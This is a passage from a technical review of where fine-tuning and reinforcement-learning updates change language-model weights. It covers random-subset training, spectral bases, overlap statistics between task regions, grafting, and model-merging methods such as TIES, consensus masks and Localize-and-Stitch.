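|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except the principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Smallest weights | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
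| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Principal weights did worst, although they are a good choice for supervised fine-tuning on math. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning use different parts of the weight matrices. Rounding could again confound the result, since the model computes its answers with bfloat16 weights and small steps take longer to show up in large weights.

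### The rotation test

The strongest evidence for the second gate is the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers without changing the model's outputs. Inside an attention head, the value matrix produces a short vector and the output matrix reads it. One can rotate that vector and build the reverse rotation into the output matrix:

new values = old values × *R*

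new output = (new values) × (reverse of *R*) × old output matrix = old output

The rotation cancels, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the individual weights in both matrices are different. Zhu and colleagues applied the rotation in layers 20 and 25, and also reordered the heads in layer 20. In both layers, the overlap between the positions changed in this run and those changed in the original run fell to chance.

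The result shows that neither the data nor a weight's position in the architecture alone determines which weights change. It doesn't show that the rotated layers learned anything different. Plain gradient descent without rounding would produce the same function with or without the rotation, because the gradients would rotate too. But AdamW and rounding treat each weight separately, so rotating the matrix can change their effects. Reordering the heads is even weaker evidence, because the changes could have moved with the heads. Comparing the outputs of the rotated and original models after training would show whether they learned the same change.

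### Random subsets

If small changes to many weights carry the skill, it may not matter much which weights are trained. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* tested this by training only a random 1% of the weights with GRPO. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the tasks were solving math problems and sorting names alphabetically. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets tried in each setting did as well as full training or better, although any two had almost no weights in common.

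Training as little as 0.05% of the weights, about 770,000 in the larger model, worked nearly as well as full training, but performance dropped sharply at 0.01%. Training a random 1% of the weights worked better than training only the first layer or only the last.

Mukherjee and colleagues showed that retraining only the weights changed by reinforcement learning is enough to learn the skill again. But if training a random 1% is also enough, their result doesn't show that the particular 20% they retrained is special. The retrained weights did end up close to their earlier values, but this shows where training tends to move those weights, not whether the skill can be learned without them.

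Training a random subset of the weights requires a much higher learning rate. Full training used 0.000001, training 1% of the weights used 0.0001, and training 0.1% used 0.001. We would expect this if many weights make similar contributions, because training a hundredth as many weights with AdamW would then require steps a hundred times as large to have the same total effect. DARE compensates similarly when it drops some entries of an update and scales up the rest.

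For a subset of 0.01% of the weights, the same rule gives a learning rate of 0.01, but the experiments used 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.004 for the larger one. Steps that large probably make training unstable, which may be why such small subsets fail. Even with the larger subsets, training collapsed more often than when all the weights were trained. The learning rate may also explain why training a random 74% of the weights fell short in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, if they left the rate at its usual value.

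*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* offers a theoretical explanation. If only a few directions in weight space matter to the model's outputs, and each involves a great many weights, then a random subset of weights would contain a piece of every important direction. Larger changes to the weights in that subset could make up for the missing ones. In 150 steps on the sorting task, about 44 directions accounted for most of the gradients. That is few compared with 490 million weights, but 150 gradients could have revealed at most 150 directions. The assumption that each direction is spread over many weights is plausible but untested.

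The models are small, and the runs are short, at 100 to 150 steps. The result may not be specific to reinforcement learning. The paper cites earlier work by Xu and Zhang in which training random subsets of 0.001% of the weights matched full supervised fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, also with higher learning rates. The random masks that did poorly on BERT might therefore have done better with higher learning rates.

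### Sparse in one basis and dense in another

A weight update can be sparse or dense depending on the directions used to describe it. Such a set of directions is called a basis. In the ordinary basis, each number in the update belongs to one weight. Suppose an update raises all four entries of a small matrix by 0.1:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

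No entry is zero, so the share unchanged is 0%. Now describe the inputs and outputs by their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, instead of one at a time:

| | Sum of inputs | Difference of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of outputs | 0.2 | 0 |
| Difference of outputs | 0 | 0 |

The update is the same, but one number now describes it. Conversely, an update that raises only the top left weight by 0.1 has one nonzero entry in the ordinary basis but four entries of 0.05 in the other basis.

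Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*. They take their basis from the singular value decomposition of each pretrained matrix, which splits it into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength:

pretrained matrix = *U* × strengths × *V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are the input directions and the columns of *U* the output directions. In the pretrained matrix, each input direction feeds only its own output direction. Zhang and colleagues take the update from reinforcement learning, keep its strongest few directions, and rewrite the result in the pretrained basis:

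*M* = *U*ᵀ × reduced update × *V*

The diagonal entries of *M* strengthen or weaken existing pairs of input and output directions, and the other entries connect the input direction of one pair to the output direction of another. Adding *U* × *M* × *V*ᵀ to the pretrained matrix gives the edited model without further training.

The table shows average accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, over 32 attempts at each.

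| Model | Directions kept | Before reinforcement learning | After it | Edited model | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights | 1% | 31.7 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 99% |
| Polaris, 4 billion | 10% | 72.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 88% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | 1% | 74.5 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 87% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion, from the pretrained model | 30% | 22.1 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 96% |

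Zhang and colleagues tried several sizes and report the smallest that kept the scores up, so the reported sizes may be slightly too small. For DeepScaleR, they count 9.0 million numbers in *M*, equal to 0.58% of the model's 1.54 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues found that about 46% of the same model's stored weights changed, or roughly 700 million. The improvement in math therefore looks compact in the basis Zhang and colleagues use, even though it is widespread among the stored weights.

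The figure of 9.0 million is hard to reconcile with the published procedure. If *M* covered only the strongest 1% of the pretrained directions, as the paper's algorithm implies, it would need only tens of thousands of numbers for the whole model. Describing the update's own strongest directions in the full pretrained basis would take a count closer to 9.0 million.

The controls also suggest that most of the compactness comes from the update itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of the update's directions without using the pretrained basis, single-attempt accuracy was similar. The pretrained basis helped more when the model had many attempts, but with 256 attempts per problem the gain was one problem out of 30. The basis also helped when merging models. Projecting onto random directions gave 36.7, and keeping only the diagonal of *M* gave 30.7, below the starting model. Most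 of the gain therefore depends on new connections between directions, not on strengthening old ones.

These results can be consistent with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the updates have nearly full rank. Rank counts every independent direction, however weak, so an update can have full rank even if a few directions account for nearly all of its effect. Rounding can also raise the rank. For example, adding 0.0001 to every entry of a 2×2 pretrained matrix with 0.02 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere is an update of rank 1 before rounding. In bfloat16, the two larger weights stay the same and the two smaller ones move up to the next value, so the stored update is half zeros and has rank 2.

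The updates to the edited models made small changes across whole matrices. Zhang and colleagues found that bfloat16 could disturb these changes, so they stored the smaller models in FP16, which is more precise.

Shen and colleagues found further evidence of compact updates in on-policy distillation. They confined later training to 16 directions per weight matrix, chosen early in the run. Distillation worked about as well as it did without this restriction, while supervised fine-tuning did much worse.

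Some updates from reinforcement learning are less compact. The edited version of JustRL, a model trained for more than 4,000 steps, scored about 43 on the 2024 AIME, compared with about 52 for the full model. The method also did less well on models that learned coding through reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models have to learn new conventions, such as the exact format of inputs and outputs, as well as recombining what they already know.

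Counting changed weights is more informative in some parts of the network than in others. Inside an attention head, the axes of the value vector are arbitrary, as the rotation test shows, so a change being sparse along them means little. A feed-forward block applies a simple function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would generally change the model's outputs. Single neurons are therefore more natural units for locating a skill than single weights inside an attention head.

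## Overlap between the regions of different tasks, and transfer across them

If fine-tuning puts each skill in its own part of the network, regions for unrelated tasks should share few weights and regions for similar tasks should share more. Panigrahi and colleagues, and later researchers, found roughly this pattern. But overlap figures are easy to misread because large regions share many weights by chance, and because all the models in a comparison start from the same pretrained weights, some of which may change easily whatever the task.

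### How to measure overlap

One-sided overlap is the fraction of one region that also lies in another:

one-sided overlap of A with B = weights in both / weights in A

If the regions differ in size, the result depends on which one comes first. Jaccard overlap treats them alike:

Jaccard overlap = weights in both / weights in either

Chance overlap is the value to expect from random regions of the same sizes. If A covers a fraction *p* of the weights and B a fraction *q*, a weight lies in both with probability *p* × *q*, so

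chance one-sided overlap of A with B = *q*

chance Jaccard overlap = *p* × *q* / (*p* + *q* − *p* × *q*)

Two random regions that each contain 1% of the weights have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%. A reported overlap of 5% is therefore small, but about ten times what chance would produce. In RoBERTa-base, two such regions would share about 8,500 weights by chance, and about 81,000 at a Jaccard overlap of 5%.

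| Size of each region | Weights in each, out of 85 million | Shared by chance | Chance Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8,500 | about 1 | 0.005% |
| 1% | 850,000 | 8,500 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 8.5 million | 850,000 | 5.3% |
| 60% | 51 million | 30.6 million | 43% |

Panigrahi and colleagues describe the overlap between their learned regions and the weights with the highest Fisher information as minimal. On SST-2, the film-review task, the Jaccard overlap was 9.2% for regions containing 0.01% of the weights and 1.9% for regions containing 1%. These overlaps are about 1,800 times and four times what would be expected by chance, respectively.

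Even this baseline can be too low, because it treats every weight as equally likely to be picked. Learned regions contain a disproportionate share of LayerNorm weights, and RoBERTa-base has only 36,864 of these. Suppose two regions of 8,500 weights each take 2,000 from LayerNorm (an invented figure). Even if those 2,000 were chosen at random within LayerNorm, the regions would share about 110 of them. A fairer baseline would draw random regions with the same number of weights from each type of matrix as the learned regions.

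### Eight tasks in one model

The most direct test of separation is a multi-task experiment in which Panigrahi and colleagues learned eight regions within one RoBERTa model. The model did about as well on each task as a model trained on that task alone. All eight regions select from the same weight update, so a weight that two regions share has the same value in both, and the regions can differ only in which weights they include.

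Most pairs of regions overlapped very little. The overlap was somewhat higher between the review tasks SST-2 and CR, and between the inference tasks SNLI and MNLI.

The amount of overlap also depended on where the search started. When Panigrahi and colleagues began all eight searches from the weights that had moved most, instead of from an empty mask, the regions overlapped more, and a larger starting mask increased the overlap further. Part of this increase comes directly from sharing a starting mask. If two regions of 8,500 weights both keep the same 850 starting weights, their one-sided overlap is at least 10%, however different the tasks are.

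To test whether a region helps with other tasks, they grafted it alone and computed

relative gain = (graft's score − pretrained score) / (multi-task score − pretrained score)

If the pretrained model scores 60 on CR, the multi-task model scores 90, and a graft of the SST-2 region scores 81, the relative gain is 70%. In the experiment, grafting the SST-2 region improved performance on CR, and vice versa. The same was true of SNLI and MNLI.

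This transfer is also evidence about whether a skill's region is unique. The SST-2 and CR regions have few weights in common, yet grafting either one raises the score on CR. Either the few shared weights account for most of the gain, or the weight update contains two largely different sets of changes that can each supply the skill. Grafting only the shared weights would show which explanation is right, but Panigrahi and colleagues don't report this test.

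MRPC and QQP are both paraphrase tasks, and the MRPC region helped with QQP, but the QQP region did not help with MRPC. The number of shared weights is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this one-way transfer. The QNLI region also helped with QQP, which Panigrahi and colleagues attribute to both tasks having questions in their inputs.

One-way transfer also occurs with whole weight updates. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained five specialists by reinforcement learning from the same supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen3 4B. The gains in the table are calculated from the paper's scores with the relative-gain formula, counting each specialist's improvement on its own test as 100%.

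| Trained on | Math (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Instructions (IFBench) | Tool use (BFCL v3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 100% | 40% | 142% | 8% | 3% |
| Coding | 26% | 100% | 35% | 5% | 6% |
| Science | 40% | 19% | 100% | 8% | −5% |
| Following instructions | 54% | 54% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| Tool use | 7% | 77% | 31% | 11% | 100% |

Training on tool use produced 77% of the coding specialist's gain on the coding test, but training on coding produced only 6% of the gain on tool use. The paper attributes this difference to the lack of tool calls and multi-turn conversations in the other four kinds of training. A one-way effect between regions could likewise come from what each task's examples cover rather than from where the weight changes lie. The full gains in coding and tool use are only about nine points each, so a one-point difference in score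 changes these percentages by about 11 percentage points.

### Grafting several regions together

Panigrahi and colleagues then grafted together the regions of several tasks, repeating this for five groups of tasks. The combined regions kept about 70% of the gain on the chosen tasks and related ones, and produced little gain on the rest. Ten further gradient steps on the joint loss raised the 70% to about 80% without much effect on the other tasks. With eight regions, one could in principle assemble a model for any of 255 combinations of tasks without training each one separately.

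The regions come from one weight update, so any weight they share has the same value in each. The missing 30% must have other causes, such as changes for one task disturbing the computation for another when the rest of the update is absent. Updates from separate training runs, however, can give the same weight different values. Ansell and colleagues found that sparsity was crucial for preventing interference between the language and task updates they added together.

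Combining parts that each have a clear function can also produce abilities that none of them has alone. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) learned masks over the components of a transformer, not its weights, for simple string operations. Combining the masks for swapping and repeating gave 56% accuracy on reversing a string, much better than either mask alone.

### Learning tasks one after another

Separate regions could also stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2. They first found each task's region in an independent fine-tuning run. As each task arrived, they trained only the weights in its region that no earlier task had used. To run the model on a task, they grafted that task's region and the regions of the earlier tasks, and left every other weight at its pretrained value.

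| Method | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| One model, trained in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Separate regions, trained in sequence | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

Plain sequential training lowered the QNLI score by about 20 points. Using separate regions avoided nearly all of that loss, but the design guarantees this. When the model answers QNLI questions, the weights trained for later tasks are reset to their pretrained values, so the later training can't lower the score. With separate regions, the model scored 86.5, essentially the same as the 87.4 that a retrained QNLI region reached in the earlier experiment.

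The AG News and SST-2 scores are more informative about separation, because those grafts also contain the changes for earlier tasks. The grafts scored 90.8 and 92.5, compared with 91.2 and 92.2 for retrained regions on their own. Losing a few weights to earlier tasks and being combined with those tasks' changes therefore had little effect on the scores.

The method needs little storage because it records only the trained weights and the task each belongs to, but someone has to identify the task and rebuild the model before it can answer. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report how a single model containing all three regions performs on QNLI, which would be a harder test of whether the skills can coexist.

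### Regions from separately fine-tuned models

He et al. compared regions from twelve RoBERTa models, each fine-tuned on a different task. Each region held 1% of the weights. Most pairs had a Jaccard overlap below 5%, and the few pairs above 10% were among the four sentiment tasks (SST-2, CR, MR and MPQA).

For those pairs, the masked weight updates had a cosine similarity close to 1, so fine-tuning had changed the shared weights in nearly the same way. This figure presumably covers only the shared weights. Two regions of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of 10% share 18% of their weights, so if all the changes were of similar size, the cosine similarity of the complete masked updates could not exceed 0.18. He et al. warn that a high cosine similarity can be misleading when the overlap is small, because it may describe only a few weights.

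The agreement in values is stronger evidence of a shared skill than the overlap in positions. The values had to agree in the multi-task model, but these models were trained separately, so their changes could have differed.

Regions for less similar tasks overlapped by an amount closer to chance. He et al. also learned 1% regions for eight image-classification tasks in CLIP, and together these covered about 7% of the model. Eight regions with no weights in common would cover 8%, and eight random ones about 7.7%. The image regions therefore overlapped slightly more than random ones would, but the difference is uncertain because the 7% figure is rounded.

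Low overlap doesn't prove that two regions hold different skills. Two random tenths of a single weight update have a Jaccard overlap of about 5%, yet DARE showed that either can replace the whole update once rescaled. A task can also have more than one good mask. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, adapted BERT to language tasks by setting some of its pretrained weights to zero. They found good masks for every task at every sparsity level they tried between 1% and 40%.

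### Overlap between reinforcement learning runs

The regions compared so far were found by searching for useful changes. Work on reinforcement learning usually defines the region as all the weights that visibly changed, so it is much larger and chance overlap is high. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs that started from the same model. The table adds Jaccard overlaps calculated from their figures.

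| What differed | Share changed in each run | One-sided overlap | Chance | Jaccard overlap | Chance Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% | 43% | 22% |
| Data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% | 27% | 9% |

The overlap was well above chance even when the seed, the data and the algorithm all differed. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable structure, which later runs might reuse to save computation. But when only the seed changed, about 40% of the updated weights were different, so training with the same data and algorithm doesn't always update the same region.

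Surprisingly, Mukherjee and colleagues found a higher one-sided overlap between two runs on different data than between two runs on the same data. Of the weights that changed in a run on answers to math problems, 67.1% had also changed in a run on general preference data. When they repeated the preference run with a new seed, only 60.6% of the weights that changed had also changed in the original run. The math run changed fewer weights, and these may have been the ones that change most easily, which would raise the overlap. Still, these figures are not evidence that the positions depend much on the task.

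Zhu and colleagues also measured the Jaccard overlap in the 13th layer, averaged over all pairs of the five runs used for their striped maps.

| Matrix | Jaccard overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.580 | 0.430 |
| Key | 0.580 | 0.413 |
| Value | 0.597 | 0.467 |
| Attention output | 0.552 | 0.373 |
| Feed-forward down | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| Feed-forward up | 0.578 | 0.443 |
| Feed-forward gate | 0.575 | 0.437 |

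Much of this agreement, which they call consistently high, is expected by chance, because around 60% of the weights in this layer changed in a typical run. At that density, a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in another, compared with the 60% expected by chance. Two of the five runs produced successive versions of the same model, which may also raise the average a little.

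### Shared skill or shared starting point

The extra overlap in reinforcement learning need not come from a shared skill. Suppose half of the weights change easily, with a probability of 90% in any run, and the other half change with a probability of 30%. The runs are otherwise independent, and the task makes no difference. Then

share changed in each run = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%

share changed in both = 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 45%

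Jaccard overlap = 0.45 / (0.60 + 0.60 − 0.45) = 60%

The chance formula gives 43% for regions of this size. The overlap in this invented example is close to the figures for the value and query matrices, although its two runs have learned nothing in common.

Weights differ in how easily they visibly change, because rounding hides larger movements in large weights than in small ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights included more small weights than expected by chance. Their rotation test also suggests that the starting point explains the overlap, since the overlap fell to chance in the rewritten layers even though the task was the same. A better baseline for each run would be random regions with the same mixture of small and large weights.

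The same issue affects masks that keep a model's largest weights, since fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly. *PARP* (2021) chose weights this way in XLSR, a speech model pretrained on many languages. After further training, a mask found for one language worked for others with minimal extra error. This transfer is useful for compression, but it may only show that the large pretrained weights are the same for every language.

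The directions of a weight update depend on both the starting point and the data. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) took the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update and measured how much these sets overlapped between two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a matrix with 2,000 outputs, two random sets would score 0.008. In the small language model SmolLM2, runs on different data scored 0.12 to 0.13, and runs that differed only in their seed scored 0.34 to 0.51.

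Some directions therefore recur regardless of the data, but runs on the same data share many more. In the same paper, updates from unrelated data had cosine similarities of only 0.001 to 0.006. Fine-tuning can thus use some of the same directions for different tasks while making almost unrelated changes along them.

By this standard, the sentiment regions are the best case for a shared skill, because they overlap far more than other pairs and their shared weights changed in the same way. The reinforcement learning overlaps are high even between runs trained very differently, but they are based only on whether a weight changed. Comparing the signs of the changes at the shared positions would show whether the runs also learned something in common there.

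### Stability across seeds

Whether a 5% overlap between two tasks is low depends on how much two regions for the same task overlap. Panigrahi and colleagues call this same-task overlap large but give no figure, and as of December 2026 no published work appears to report the Jaccard overlap of sparse grafting regions learned from different seeds. If it were 90%, then 5% between tasks would indicate real separation, but if it were 10%, most of the difference between tasks could be noise in the search.

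In related methods, agreement across seeds varies with the size of the units. *Circuit Compositions* found identical masks across seeds in five runs on the same string operation, but those masks select whole components. *MechSparse* (2026) scores components to decide which ones to train. Repeating the scoring with a second seed gave a Jaccard overlap of 0.967 for the selected feed-forward blocks and 0.560 for the selected attention heads. The paper attributes the lower figure to heads with nearly equal scores close to the cutoff. A mask over 85 million weights would have far more of these near-ties.

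Damirchi and colleagues compared sparse subnetworks inside LoRA's matrices that were chosen using different small samples of the same image dataset. The subnetworks overlapped heavily. On a dataset of traffic signs, one selection method chose exactly the same subnetwork across samples in every layer.

Masks over the weights of small image networks were less stable. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) trained a network several times from the same initial weights, changing only the order of the data, and then removed the smallest weights. Some weights survived in one run but not in another, so the paper suggests that there may be no single best mask.

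The region that grafting finds can vary with both the mask search and the fine-tuning, and a test should separate the two. Repeating the search on one fine-tuned model would show how much the search results vary, and repeating the fine-tuning as well would show whether training puts the skill in the same weights each time.

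## Merging models by their located regions

Model merging combines several models fine-tuned from one pretrained model into a single model, using only arithmetic on their weights. It is useful when developers have the fine-tuned models but not the training data, or when training on every task at once would cost too much. If each skill depends on a small region, and regions for different tasks share few weights, it should be possible to merge the models by copying each region's fine-tuned values into the pretrained model and leaving the other weights unchanged. He et al. built a method on this idea, and it works well on small models. But skills can interfere with each other even when they share no weights, and some models trained by reinforcement learning have proved hard to merge despite their sparse updates.

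### Task arithmetic and interference

The simplest method, task arithmetic, comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It adds up the weight updates, scales the total by a single number α, and adds the result to the pretrained model:

merged weights = pretrained weights + α × (update 1 + update 2 + ... + update *n*)

If α is 1/*n*, the result is the plain average of the fine-tuned models. Developers usually try several values of α on labeled examples and keep the best. Subtracting an update can make a model forget a task or write less toxic text.

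Merging models by addition lowers accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of tasks. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2024) measured this on CLIP, an image classifier. On eight tasks, the separate models averaged 92.8% and the merged model 70.8%. On 20 tasks, the figures were 91.3% and 60.6%, compared with 56.1% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

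The usual explanation is interference, in which updates for different tasks change the same weights in conflicting ways. If one task raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the sum is zero, and both tasks lose a change they may have needed. Unrelated tasks should interfere less. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for simplified classification tasks, that adding updates works if the tasks are unrelated or aligned. According to a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition relies on the updates being roughly orthogonal, meaning their cosine similarity is close to zero. By that standard, small regions that share few weights should be ideal.

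### TIES-Merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two sources of interference. Small changes that do little for their own task can dilute an important change from another model, and changes with opposite signs can cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. Trim: in each update, keep the 20% of changes that are largest in size and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the trimmed changes and take the sign of the total.
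3. Average: take the mean of the trimmed changes that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

As formulas, for each weight,

elected sign = sign(sum of trimmed changes)

merged change = mean of the trimmed changes with the elected sign

merged weight = pretrained weight + λ × merged change

Here λ scales the whole merged update and defaults to 1. If three models change a weight by 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, the total is 0.3, so the elected sign is positive. The merged change is the mean of 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.35, whereas a plain average of all three would give 0.1.

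With labeled examples for tuning, TIES scored 76.9 on seven language tasks with T5-large, compared with 73.3 for task arithmetic and 88.8 for separate models. On eight image tasks with a small version of CLIP, the scores were 73.6, 70.1 and 90.5, respectively. In both cases, TIES closed less than a quarter of the gap between task arithmetic and separate models.

Yadav and colleagues also removed the method's steps one at a time. Without trimming, the score fell by 1.5 points for T5-base but by only 0.1 for models adapted with (IA)³, a method that trains a few vectors to rescale activations. For the (IA)³ models, the signs of the changes mattered far more than which weights the trimming step selected. When the researchers replaced the elected signs with those of a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the merged score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1.

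### Merging without shared weights

Giving each task its own weights would solve the problem if the only problem were that tasks compete for the same weights. Wang and colleagues tried this with CLIP by randomly splitting its weights into eight equal parts and fine-tuning a different part for each of eight tasks. No weight changed for more than one task, so summing the updates preserved all of them.

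The merged model still retained only 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what they call task interference, rather than competition for weights. A change made for one task alters the activations that reach another task's weights, so those weights no longer receive the inputs they had during training.

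This is strong evidence against treating a region as a self-contained module. But each part was chosen at random and held an eighth of the weights, so regions that are much smaller might interfere with each other less.

### Consensus masks

Wang and colleagues then asked whether one could recover a single task from the summed update of ordinary fine-tuned models. For each weight there are two options. Keeping the summed change gives an error equal to the other tasks' combined change, while discarding it gives an error equal to the task's own change. Choosing the smaller error, with an adjustable factor λ, gives the mask for task *t*:

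mask = 1 where |update *t*| ≥ λ × |summed update − update *t*|, and 0 elsewhere

They call these TALL-masks and choose λ for each task on validation data. Applying a task's mask to the summed update recovers nearly all of the accuracy on that task. On 20 image tasks, the masked models averaged 90.6% accuracy, against 91.3% for the separate models, and took about a seventh of the storage space. However, the user has to know which task an input belongs to, and the masks keep between a quarter and a half of the weights, as He and colleagues found.

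To build one model for all tasks, Wang and colleagues count how many masks contain each weight.

| Masks containing the weight | Name | Treatment in the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Catastrophic | Reset to its pretrained value |
| One | Selfish | Reset to its pretrained value |
| Two or more | General | Keeps the summed change |
| All | Universal (a subset of general) | Keeps the summed change |

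As a formula, with a threshold *k* that is normally 2,

consensus mask = 1 where at least *k* task masks contain the weight, and 0 elsewhere

merged weights = pretrained weights + α × consensus mask × summed update

The category names can be misleading. If eight tasks all raise a weight by 0.1, the others' combined change is 0.7 for each task. With λ at 0.4, no mask contains the weight, so the method classes it as catastrophic even though every task makes the same change. If four tasks instead raise the weight by 0.1 and four lower it by 0.1, every mask contains it, although its summed change is zero. The number of masks containing a weight reflects how well the summed change can stand in for each task's own change, not how many tasks need the weight.

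The method still helps, especially with many tasks. With a larger CLIP model, it raised task arithmetic's score from 84.8% to 86.2% on eight tasks and from 74.0% to 78.9% on 20. When applied on top of TIES, it gave smaller gains and occasionally a slight loss.

### Localize-and-Stitch

He and colleagues keep much less of each update. Their method, Localize-and-Stitch, learns a mask for each model separately, as grafting does, and then copies all the regions into one pretrained model. To learn a mask, they give each weight a score *S*, as in the grafting search, and minimize

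loss(pretrained weights + σ(*S*) × weight update) + λ × sum of σ(*S*)

The second term is the L1 penalty, which charges every weight the same price for a place in the region. It adds a term to the slope for each score:

slope for the score = σ(*S*) × (1 − σ(*S*)) × (movement × slope for the weight + λ)

A score rises only when this slope is negative. He and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, so for a score to rise, taking the whole change would have to lower the loss by more than about 0.00001. Scores start at 3 for the weights that moved most, which gives a mask entry of 0.95, and at 0 for the others, which gives 0.5. After ten passes over 64 examples per class, He and colleagues round every entry to zero or one, leaving a region of about 1% of the weights.

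The second step, stitching, combines the regions:

merged weight = pretrained weight + sum over tasks of (mask × change) / number of masks containing the weight

A weight in only one region gets its fine-tuned value, and a weight in several regions gets the average of its fine-tuned values from those models. A weight in no region keeps its pretrained value. There is no α to tune, so adding another model later requires only one new mask. A data-free version skips the search and uses the 5% of weights that changed most in each model.

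A small example shows how the two rules differ. In it, TIES keeps the three largest of each update's five changes, because keeping 20% would leave only one. Each stitching mask contains two weights and stands for the result of a search.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Update B | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
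| A after trimming | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 |
| **Merged change, TIES** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Mask for A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask for B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Merged change, stitching** | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

At weight 2, the trimmed changes add up to 0.20, so TIES elects a positive sign, keeps B's 0.50 and discards A's −0.30. When only two models conflict, TIES always keeps the change with the larger magnitude. Stitching averages the two changes and gets 0.10, which is far from either model's change.

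Stitching therefore doesn't resolve direct conflicts any better, but its small regions produce fewer of them. It can also keep a small but useful change, such as B's 0.10 at weight 5, that trimming by size would remove.

### Results on RoBERTa, CLIP and GPT2-XL

He et al. merged the twelve RoBERTa models and the eight CLIP models whose regions they had compared. The table gives average scores in percent. RegMean sets the merged matrices so that each layer's outputs stay close to those of the separate models. AdaMerging learns a scale for each task and layer by making the merged model's predictions on the test inputs more confident.

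| Method | Data needed | 12 language tasks | 8 vision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Separate grafts, 1% of weights | Labeled examples | 80.4 | 89.5 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | Labeled examples | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| Localize-and-Stitch without data | None | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| RegMean | Over 1,600 examples per task | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| Consensus masks with task arithmetic | Labeled examples | 71.5 | 73.7 |
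| Task arithmetic, tuned | Labeled examples | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| TIES, tuned | Labeled examples | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| AdaMerging | All test inputs, unlabeled | 63.7 | 80.1 |

Localize-and-Stitch has the best language score and nearly ties AdaMerging on vision. The exact form of the mask search matters little here too. When He and colleagues stitched together regions found by the 2023 grafting search, the merged models scored 76.3 on language and 78.1 on vision.

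Stitching's advantage comes mainly from merging dissimilar tasks. On four sentiment tasks merged alone, stitching scored 88.0, task arithmetic 87.8 and TIES 87.5. On four dissimilar tasks, stitching scored 83.1, task arithmetic 80.2 and TIES 81.2. In the full merge of twelve tasks, the sentiment tasks lost at most two points, but TREC question classification fell from 93.8 to 78.2 and SNLI, a sentence-pair task, fell from 79.1 to 62.1.

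In the rows for separate grafts, reducing each update to 1% of the weights lowers accuracy by about one point on each set of tasks. Combining the regions lowers it by another 4.5 points on language and 9.6 on vision.

Overlap between regions can account for only part of the vision loss. The eight 1% regions together change about 7% of the model's weights, so on average at least about three quarters of a region's weights belong to that region alone. This is consistent with the experiment by Wang and colleagues in which tasks interfered without sharing any weights. Each skill fits into a small region but works less well once the other regions have changed the activations around it.

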